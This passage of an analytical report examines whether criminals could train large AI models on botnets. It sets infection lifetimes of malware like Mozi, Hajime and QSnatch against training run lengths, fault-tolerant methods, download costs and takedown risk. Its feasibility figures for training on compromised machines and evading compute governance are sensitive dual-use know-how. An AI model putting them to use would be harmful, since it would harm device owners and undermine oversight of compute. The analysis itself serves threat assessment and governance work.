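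### How long attackers keep capable machines

MITRE dates the 7777 botnet's activity from August 2023 to August 2025, but a single infection may have lasted only until the router next restarted. The malware was stored in a folder that the router empties when it restarts.

TV boxes can stay infected for much longer if the malware is preinstalled. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had built the malware into the boxes and sold criminals access to them, mostly for advertising fraud and for routing traffic through people's home internet connections. According to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices*, the malware had been in development since at least 2024 and reinstalled itself when owners removed it. The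 security firm Synthient advised owners to throw the boxes away.

Such an infection could last from the first time the owner switches on the box until it is thrown out, which may be years. These are probably the longest infections in this group, but neither account reports how long individual boxes stayed infected or how often they were switched on. The operator could still lose control of all the boxes at once. Google and its partners took down the domains and servers behind the 1.3 million boxes, and expected the same action to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices.

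For personal computers, the closest evidence is the European providers' records of Windows malware. About 10% of infections in the 2020–21 records lasted more than 180 days, so an operator could find some computers that stay infected for the length of a training run. But the records cover whole households and don't show whether the infected computer was a gaming PC or an old laptop. A gaming PC might stay infected for less time because its owner is more likely to notice a slow game, or for longer because its owner has switched off security software to speed up the PC. An infected gaming PC would also contribute little to training while its owner was playing.

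Servers stay on, but companies watch them more closely. Air and colleagues quote a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. This figure measures single intrusions, but it covers all kinds of company, most of which were probably not hacked for their GPUs. It also ends at detection, and an attacker may keep some access for a while afterwards. A company that rents GPUs by the hour, or whose staff queue to use them, has a reason to ask why they are busy. Morag advises companies to record the normal processor, memory and graphics use of machines that shouldn't be doing heavy computation, which would make this kind of theft easier to spot.

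Training would also put a heavier load on its hosts than botnets put on the hosts that researchers have timed. A router that passes on someone else's traffic or a few login attempts gives its owner little reason to investigate. Under the constant load of training or cryptocurrency mining, an RTX 4090 can draw about 450 watts, so its owner would hear the fans and pay for the electricity. Stays measured on quiet hosts are therefore likely to be longer than stays on training hosts, although an operator could reduce the load by using only part of the processor and accepting a slower run.

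The measurements from Hajime, Mozi and Raptor Train and from the providers' records don't show how long a home computer with a powerful graphics card stays in a botnet, how long a GPU server does, or how much sooner either would leave if it ran at full load. The best-measured hosts that last as long as a training run are the storage boxes infected with QSnatch, half of which were still infected after 76 days. But it would take 20 of the largest boxes in the table to hold one 10-billion-parameter model.

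## Training runs on machines that fail or leave

The median QSnatch infection lasts 76 days, which is longer than many training runs but shorter than all of the largest ones for which Epoch AI has figures.

### How long training takes

Epoch AI lists training times for notable AI models, excluding fine-tuned models. The six runs that used the most compute each took 89 to 104 days. The length of smaller runs varies much more.

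| Model | Developer and year | Calculation, relative to GPT-3 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google, 2018 | 0.001 | 4 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, 2022 | 0.3 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 68 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | 12 | 180 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 120 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 | 1,100 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG, 2025 | 9 | 133 |

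The list ends in July 2025, so it has none of 2026's flagship models.

The length of a run depends on the hardware as much as on the model. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, needed 90 days to do less than a third of the calculation that OpenAI had done in 15 days. A botnet operator with weak hosts would be even worse off, so the times in the table are closer to minimums for a botnet than to typical values. Even a small model can take over a month. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives pre-training times (the main phase, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text) of 36 days for a 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for a 7-billion-parameter one. The developers expected about 215 days for their 40-billion-parameter model.

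The largest runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects this to stop at around nine months, probably near 2027. A developer who starts a very long run is stuck with today's chips and methods, and at some point would do better to wait. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date, and that each day of a newly started run achieves more every year, at a growth rate g. A run of length L then produces useful work in proportion to

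L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months. A botnet operator doesn't buy chips, so only the progress in algorithms would count, and the ceiling would be about 11 months.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new text, is much quicker. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes 16 fine-tuning runs of 1 to 3.3 billion tokens each. The main run covered 1 trillion tokens in 42 days, and at that speed each fine-tuning run would have taken between one hour and a little over three. A host that stayed for a day could take part in a whole run, but the main run used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each to reach that speed.

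### Failures inside data centres

Machines in data centres also drop out of training runs. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Another 47 interruptions were planned. The cluster still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

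Newer figures are somewhat better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, which spent 95% to 97% of its time training. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. At the newer rate, each server interrupts the job about once every 14 months. Mozi's hosts disappeared after about two days on average, so they left roughly 200 times as often as a server interrupted the job.

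Failure counts depend on what engineers count as a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, more than 400 a day, yet 97% of the time was still productive. Most of these were presumably small faults that the system could fix quickly. Some failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same machines solved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU job. Restarting would be less useful to a botnet operator, who has often lost access to the machine.

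How quickly a run recovers can matter more than how often it fails. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) notes that Meta recorded over 40 interruptions in two weeks while training OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 992 GPUs. That is about three a day, compared with nearly eight for Llama 3. But dealing with failures took up 56% of OPT's training time, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), while Llama 3 lost less than 10%.

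Failures also become more frequent as a job uses more machines. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes, so a job that needed every link would run for only about that long, on average, before one failed.

### What checkpoints can and can't do

In ordinary training, one missing machine stops the rest, and one slow machine slows them all down. Checkpoints limit the loss, but saving them takes time too. If a save takes c minutes, the run saves every τ minutes, and interruptions come every M minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly

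c/τ + τ/(2M)

because an interruption destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when τ = √(2cM). Jaghouar and colleagues needed 60 seconds to save their 10-billion-parameter model to disk. If interruptions came every three hours, as they did for Llama 3, a run with that saving time should save every 19 minutes and would lose about 10% of its time. If they came every ten minutes, it would lose about 45%. These figures leave out the time needed to find a replacement machine and restart, and once that takes longer than the usual gap between interruptions, the run makes hardly any progress.

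Checkpoints therefore work well when machines rarely leave, as in a data centre. If machines leave often, the run needs a way to continue without them.

### Continuing without the missing machine

DiLoCo lets machines communicate less often, but in its original form every machine still waits for all the others at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

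The Google team divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own full copy of the model. The learners train independently and send their changes to a central program, the syncer, one piece of the model at a time. The syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners have replied, usually one in the team's experiments. It then allows a short grace period for others, averages the changes it has received, and sends the result back. The average gives more weight to learners that have processed more text and leaves out any that are missing.

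The team tested the method by simulating chips that each failed about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, that is a failure roughly every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the available computing time went into useful training.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training that can shrink to the working chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
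| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The team also trained a 5-billion-parameter model while simulating failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests when trained with eight learners, and 69.7 with ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips. The team used thousands of real chips and simulated each failure by training on less text at that step.

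The method also works with machines that come and go on a schedule. In one experiment, four learners were always present and up to 12 more joined for part of the run, to imitate computing power that is available only at certain hours. The run took 62% of the time the four would have needed alone, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips, and showed no clear loss of quality. Home computers that are switched off at night would produce a similar pattern, but in the experiment the four permanent learners did more than half the work.

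A botnet would lack some of the conditions behind these results. The chips inside each learner still work in lockstep, and they fail about once a year. The syncer runs on machines that the team chose for their stability, but a botnet's syncer would be an obvious target for a takedown. Adding learners also reduces quality. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy of the model to eight under DiLoCo reduces quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 copies, which nobody has tested, suggests a run would need six times as much computation to reach the same quality.

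### What a newcomer has to receive

A replacement machine usually needs the current model and Adam's two running averages, so the download is three times the size of the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is 120 GB. Sending all of it from one host at 60 megabits per second would take nearly four and a half hours, though several hosts could each send part of it.

Machines joining INTELLECT-1 took 30 to 60 minutes to download the model, over connections of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. Jaghouar and colleagues tried two ways of adding them. In the first, the other machines kept training while the newcomer downloaded the model from one of them. The newcomer skipped the current round and contributed an update of zero at the next exchange. This worked, but the newcomers' errors rose briefly in their first steps. In the second, all the machines paused training until the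 download finished. The team chose the second method because it added machines only every few days. A run that paused for a newcomer every hour would spend at least half its time waiting, so it would have to accept the brief rise in errors or admit newcomers in batches.

The newcomer also needs training text. The organisers of Covenant-72B, a model that participants trained over the internet from 2025 to 2026, kept the text in online storage, and each participant downloaded its next portion in advance. Late joiners got the model from checkpoints kept by a validator, a participant that also scored everyone's contributions. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* reports that the validator sometimes ran out of memory or failed in other ways, which could leave participants out of step with the rest. An operator could avoid relying on one machine by having hosts send the model to each other, but then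 enough hosts would have to hold a current copy at all times.

Some methods also lose useful work when a machine leaves. After each round, Covenant-72B's participants sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and stored the rest to add to the next round's changes. If a participant had left for good, its unsent changes would have been lost.

### Models trained over the internet

| Run | Parameters | Machines | Duration | Arrivals and departures |
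|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer run, 2021 | 72.5 million | Volunteers' consumer hardware | 22 days | A changing set of volunteers |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 4 to 14 servers with eight H100s each | 42 days | 30 contributors; 4 of 12 servers lost at once |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | 72 billion | About 17 contributors at a time, with at least eight B200s each | About 3½ to 6 months | At least 70 contributors |

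The INTELLECT-1 training run dropped any server that stopped responding for six seconds and continued with the rest. This worked when servers left one at a time. When four of the 12 servers disappeared together, training became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues call such losses rare in practice, but they would be more common in a botnet.

The largest of these runs also had the most open membership. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with suitable hardware join and rewarded participants in cryptocurrency. Each participant trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates that the software had compressed more than 146-fold. The system used at most 20 contributions a round. On average, it had 24.4 participants and used contributions from 16.9 of them, partly because it rejected submissions that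 failed its checks. Spare participants could quickly replace those that left.

The duration in the table is an estimate. Covenant AI started the run on 12 September 2025. Epoch AI described it as still under way in late December, and Lidin and colleagues published the finished model in March 2026. At the reported pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens without a pause would have taken about 80 days, so the run must have been slower for part of the time. The number of participants fell at one point, and the team had to add about a week of training to reach its target.

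With 24.4 participants present on average and at least 70 in total, the mean time each took part was at most about a third of the run, or five to nine weeks. A typical participant may have stayed for much less, since a few that never left would raise the mean.

Despite the departures, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was still a long way behind the best models of early 2026.

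All three runs in the table gave each contributor a full copy of the model, so every contributor needed enough memory to hold it. Pluralis Research has instead split models between machines, so that consumer GPUs can take part. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and another with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers. Splitting becomes more practical as models grow, because the computation in each layer grows with the square of the layer's width, while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to the width. Long describes an earlier experiment that assigned several machines to each part of a 1-billion-parameter model and redirected work when one failed. Training was about 20% slower than it would have been in a data centre.

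Machines that leave often could more easily help with reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successful answers. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), contributors only ran the current model to produce answers, at their own pace, while separate machines did the training. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the run, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model. If a contributor left, the run would have lost only that contributor's unfinished answers. A botnet operator could use infected machines this way only if it already had a good model and some reliable machines to train it on. Each infected machine would also need to run the model and keep downloading new versions, since the answers should come from a version only a few updates old.

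### How far such training could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is technically feasible even at the scale of the largest models, but that developers who train this way probably won't gather enough computing power to reach that scale this decade. Bandwidth was the less serious problem. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways of reducing traffic, and Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections. However, the known techniques may not all work together at scale.

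The largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest data-centre runs. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest models, so on those trends they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last. The largest active network it found, the one training Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. Epoch AI estimated that such a network could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on two earlier projects that pooled computers worldwide, Bitcoin and Folding@home.

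Folding@home resembles a botnet more closely than Bitcoin does, because its volunteers simulated how proteins move using spare time on computers they already had, whereas Bitcoin miners buy specialised machines and earn money by keeping them running. Long estimates that at its peak, in March 2020, Folding@home had over 2 million devices performing 1.2 × 10^18 calculations a second, which by his figures equals about 1,200 H100s. Anthropic estimated that two million infected TV boxes equal about 40 H100s, though it measured the boxes on running a model. Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak rate twice as high as Long does, and calculates that 100 days at that rate would provide 2 × 10^25 calculations, about as many as training GPT-4 took.

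However, volunteers joined in such numbers because of the coronavirus pandemic, and Long calls the peak temporary. A 100-day training run would have needed them to stay. The peak doesn't show how long each device stayed or how many hours a day it was on. Folding@home could also give each computer its own piece of the simulation and wait for the result, so a computer that switched off delayed only its own piece. Two million home computers training one model would have to keep exchanging updates, and under DiLoCo the model would probably lose far more quality than researchers have ever measured.

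### How these machines differ from infected ones

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show that a run can continue for months while machines come and go, but their machines were unlike those in botnets. Each run used at most a few dozen machines at a time, each with eight data-centre GPUs. INTELLECT-1's slowest connections were about eight times as fast as a typical home upload. The contributors wanted the run to succeed or wanted the reward, so they had reason to keep their machines on and repair them.

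Departures become much more frequent as the number of machines grows. If 17 contributors each stayed for a month, one would leave about every two days. With 10,000 contributors, one would leave about every four minutes. Software that handles the smaller number by pausing everyone for each newcomer would need a different design for the larger one. The volunteer run of 2021 used the machines most like home computers in a botnet, and its model was about a thousandth the size of Covenant-72B.

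## Calculations that set host lifetimes against run lengths

These calculations use the example of a 42-day training run, which is how long INTELLECT-1 took. Most of the infected devices whose lifetimes researchers have measured are far too weak for such a run, so the results show what host lifetimes alone would allow if the hosts had suitable processors. The lifetimes are measured, but the number of hosts, the connection speeds and the operator's average period of control are assumptions.

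### If every host had to stay to the end

Under the rigid method of training, the run stops if a host leaves. In the Dutch provider's records that Rodríguez and colleagues analysed, three quarters of the Windows infections ended within 26 days and three quarters of the Mirai infections within 24, so fewer than a quarter of either lasted long enough for a 42-day run. The median QSnatch infection lasted 76 days, so more than half of those lasted long enough.

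These shares describe new infections. An operator would start the run on hosts already in the botnet, which tend to stay longer. If S(u) is the share of infections that last longer than u days and m is their mean length, then in a steady botnet the share of today's hosts that will stay at least another t days is

(1/m) × ∫ S(u) du, from u = t to infinity

The integral is the area under the survival curve beyond day t, and the whole area is m. The records give only a few points on each curve, but these are enough to set limits. For Windows malware, m is 36 days. At most half of the infections outlast the first day and at most a quarter outlast day 26, so the first 42 days account for at most 13 + 4 = 17 of the 36 days. At least 19 days, or 53% of the area, therefore lie beyond day 42.

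| Malware | New infections that last 42 days | Hosts already present that stay another 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 10–25% | 53–78% |
| Mirai | under 25% | 12–67% |
| QSnatch | 50–75% | 70–80% |

Even the best of these figures is too low for a run that needs every host. A 10-billion-parameter model would need 20 of the largest storage boxes. If each box had a 70% to 80% chance of staying in the botnet, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 stayed would be between about 0.1% and 1%.

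The table also counts a device as present while it reboots. Herwig and colleagues quote a rate of about one reboot a month for home routers in developed countries. If reboots happen at random at that rate, only about a quarter of routers would get through 42 days without one.

### If other hosts can take over

In an elastic run, a new host can replace one that leaves. Mohammed and colleagues measured a mean session of 48.8 hours in Mozi. A six-week run lasts 1,008 hours, so the host in each place would be replaced about 21 times. Keeping 10,000 places filled would take 10,000 × 24 / 48.8, or about 4,900, new hosts a day, and a host would leave about every 18 seconds.

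| Hosts | Mean stay | Departures per place in 42 days | Arrivals a day to hold 10,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozi, 2025 (sessions) | 48.8 hours | 21 | 4,900 |
| Raptor Train | 17 days | 2.5 | 590 |
| Windows malware (infection spells) | 36 days | 1.2 | 280 |
| QSnatch (infection spells) | 108 days | 0.4 | 90 |

The lower rows probably understate the interruptions, because infection spells include reboots.

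Mozi already receives arrivals at about the rate in the table, although nobody is running it. With about 12,500 hosts and the same mean session, it must receive about 6,100 arrivals a day to stay the same size. A run with 10,000 places would need four fifths of the botnet. Over six weeks, the run would need about 206,000 arrivals. Most would be devices coming back after a reboot, so the run would involve far fewer devices, but every arrival would need a current copy of the model.

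A real training run has withstood departures at about half this rate. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, leaving 62 at the end. If about 62 were present throughout, the full set was replaced about ten times and the mean stay was about four days. The final model was close to a reference model trained in the usual way, and the system got 63% as much training out of its hardware as a cluster of H100s would have.

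Departures did so little harm because of the system's design, which splits the model into seven slices and keeps a copy of each on several machines. Separate programs, which don't need a GPU, send each piece of text through one machine per slice, choose faster machines more often, and skip any that don't respond. Machines with the same slice average their parameters from time to time. In experiments with smaller models of about 1 billion parameters, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

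Ordinary churn would stay well within that limit. On INTELLECT-1's schedule of one exchange every 45 minutes, about 1.5% of Mozi's hosts would leave between exchanges. Hajime would lose 6% or 7%, because its 40,000 hosts and 84,000 new keys a day imply a mean session of about 11 hours.

### Time spent joining

A new host can't start training until it has downloaded the model. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), which takes 3.1 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. That would leave the median Hajime host, which stays about 5 hours, with less than two hours for training, while the median Mozi host would have about seven. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 19 minutes to download, a small fraction of even the median Hajime host's stay.

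These times don't include downloading Adam's two running averages. With the parameters and both averages stored at 32 bits per value, the download for the 70-billion-parameter model is 840 GB and takes nearly 19 hours, longer than most sessions in either botnet. The download for the smaller model would take just under two hours.

Newcomers may also have to catch up, because the model changes while they download it. In the Pluralis run, a contributor downloaded its slice of the model, then spent 400 training steps receiving averaged parameters without doing any work. For another 100 steps it processed text to refresh its copy of Adam's running averages, but the system still left its parameters out of the average. If each sample of text was 2,000 to 4,000 tokens long, the 500 steps took about three to seven hours. Many Hajime hosts would leave in that time, before contributing anything.

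Hosts that leave early waste little of a botnet's capacity. The shorter half of the 2025 sessions made up at most 11% of the hours that hosts spent in the botnet, and the share was also small in the earlier Mozi data.

A lognormal curve, a common choice for skewed data like these, shows how far this might go. Fitted to Mozi's median and mean, it gives these shares:

| Sessions | Share of sessions | Share of host-hours |
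|---|---|---|
| Shorter than 3.1 hours, the 140 GB download | 25% | under 1% |
| Longer than a day | 32% | 90% |
| Longer than a week | 6% | 57% |

The true curve may differ from the fitted one, because only two published numbers are available to fit. But no host can spend more than 3.1 hours downloading, so downloading can't take up more than 3.1 / 48.8, or about 6%, of all host-hours, whatever the curve. In practice, several hosts might take a place in the run and leave within hours before one arrives that stays for weeks.

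Sending the copies takes longer. In a botnet of steady size, each departing host is replaced by one that needs a copy, so if hosts supply one another, each has to upload one copy on average during its stay. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, uploading 140 GB takes 5.2 hours, which is 11% of Mozi's mean session but almost half of Hajime's. With Adam's averages included, it takes 31 hours, or 64% of Mozi's mean session, and the same connections also have to carry the regular updates that hosts exchange.

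Host turnover limits the size of the model, because each new host needs a copy. A 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek v3, would take about 50 hours to upload at 16 bits per parameter, slightly longer than the average Mozi host stays in the botnet. Hosts would spend all their upload capacity sending the model to new hosts and have none left for training. If the operator sent the copies from its own servers instead, keeping 10,000 hosts training a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 64 gigabits per second around the clock, which network companies could easily notice.

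Splitting the model across machines allows a larger model, because each new machine downloads only one slice. Each slice in the Pluralis run had about 1.2 billion parameters, which would take about 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, including Adam's averages. Splitting also adds traffic during training, since the machines have to pass intermediate results from slice to slice for every piece of text.

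### A takedown during the run

If the risk of a takedown is the same every day, the chance that a run of L days finishes before one comes is

e^(−L/M)

where M is the operator's average period of control in days. KV lasted 22 months and Kimwolf five, so the table uses averages of two years and six months. The third row supposes that training makes the botnet three times as likely to be taken down, for instance because of its heavy traffic. The last column is the length at which, by Epoch AI's estimate, developers do best to stop a run.

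| Average period of control | 42-day run | 90-day run | 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Six months | 79% | 61% | 24% |
| Two years, but three times the risk during training | 84% | 69% | 34% |

The risk of a takedown is probably not constant, although assuming that it is simplifies the calculation. A takedown can take more than a year to prepare, so the risk is probably low in a botnet's first months and higher later, at least until defenders lose interest. The five periods of control in the takedown table are too few to show how the risk changes over time.

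The distribution of control periods hardly affects a six-week run's chance of finishing if the run starts at a random point in the botnet's life. The chance of a takedown in the next L days is then at most L/M for any distribution with an average control period of M days. At least 94% of six-week runs would finish with a two-year average and at least 77% with a six-month average, compared with 94% and 79% under constant risk. The distribution matters a lot for long runs. If every botnet lasted exactly six months, an 8.6-month run could never finish, although under constant risk it would have a 24% chance.

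The two-year figure is less certain than the formula, and may be too low because it leaves out undetected botnets. Takedowns of different botnets also aren't independent. The operation of March 2026 hit four at once, so an operator who split a run between two related botnets might lose both.

Losses smaller than a takedown can also exceed what a run tolerates. The hosts that Mozi suddenly lost at one provider in December 2022 may have been as much as 27% of its average daily size. If all of Mozi's hosts had been in one run, participation could have fallen below 85%, the level at which quality suffered in the Pluralis experiments. A botnet concentrated in a few networks would face such losses much more often than a takedown.

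### Whether churn is the deciding obstacle

The argument that churn rules out training on a botnet assumes that one missing machine stops the rest. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) supports this assumption in general terms but doesn't discuss botnets. When hardware fails, all the machines sit idle until someone repairs it, and Meta needed more than a hundred restarts to train OPT. The known remedies either add delay at every restart or keep spare machines waiting. The paper describes frequent failures on a large scale as a more serious problem that these remedies hadn't solved.

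The argument is correct for a rigid run, and the Mozi figures strengthen it. If a run with 10,000 places took 60 seconds to save a checkpoint, as INTELLECT-1 did, it would usually lose a host before the save finished and would make almost no progress. Avraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ordinary training software on volunteers' machines.

The opposing argument, on which several groups have based their designs, is that a training run can tolerate departures if it replaces the machines quickly. *Go With The Flow* (2025) assumes that volunteers come and go freely, so no machine knows the whole membership. Its system routes text between machines by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, like sending goods through a road network at the lowest total cost, and keeps shifting work away from bottlenecks. The Pluralis run is better evidence because it finished training a real model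 even though its machines stayed, on average, only about twice as long as Mozi's hosts.

However, that run depended on a stable core. Only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging, because a contributor that left halfway through would have spoiled part of the result for everyone. Contributors downloaded their slices from cloud storage, and one central service decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run wasn't decentralised in this respect. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues had found that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised.

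The core can tolerate some failures. In a test, the Pluralis team shut down four of its own workers during an averaging round, and the following rounds returned to normal. But a botnet operator would have to find machines for such a core. Rented servers would be the obvious choice, but police and network companies target them in takedowns. Hosts that stay for months are another possibility, but in Mozi they are rare and nobody knows what kind of devices they are.

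The central service in the Pluralis run could also turn away machines with too little memory or a slow connection, and the team settled on a minimum of 200 megabits per second. An equally selective botnet operator would have to draw the 4,900 replacements a day from far fewer hosts.

Neither Epoch AI nor *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) compares how long machines stay infected with how long a training run takes. Epoch AI expects engineers to overcome the problem of unreliable machines but doesn't calculate how much churn a run could tolerate. On botnets, the 2020 paper only warns that attackers could use hacked machines for training without their owners noticing, much as botnets mine cryptocurrency.

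The most detailed model is for someone who owns the hardware. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers a developer who avoids regulation by spreading chips over many small sites, each with the power of at most 16 H100s, joined by connections of 100 megabits per second. He estimates that 101 such sites, at a cost of $91 million, could match the computation that went into GPT-4 within two years, although at an efficiency of about 26%. Three kinds of loss reduce the efficiency of his simpler designs:

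- Exchanging updates less often costs 2% to 10%.
- Compressing the updates costs about 1%.
- Averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart costs between 10% and 85%.

Rahman's formula has no term for machines that leave, which is reasonable for a developer who bought them. A botnet run that replaced departing hosts would need a term for the time new hosts spend joining. With Mozi's mean session and the 140 GB download, that loss would be at most 6%, about the same as the loss from exchanging updates less often and much less than the usual loss from averaging many copies of the model. This comparison holds only while hosts leave independently of one another and the model is small enough to send to a new host in a small fraction of the time that host stays.
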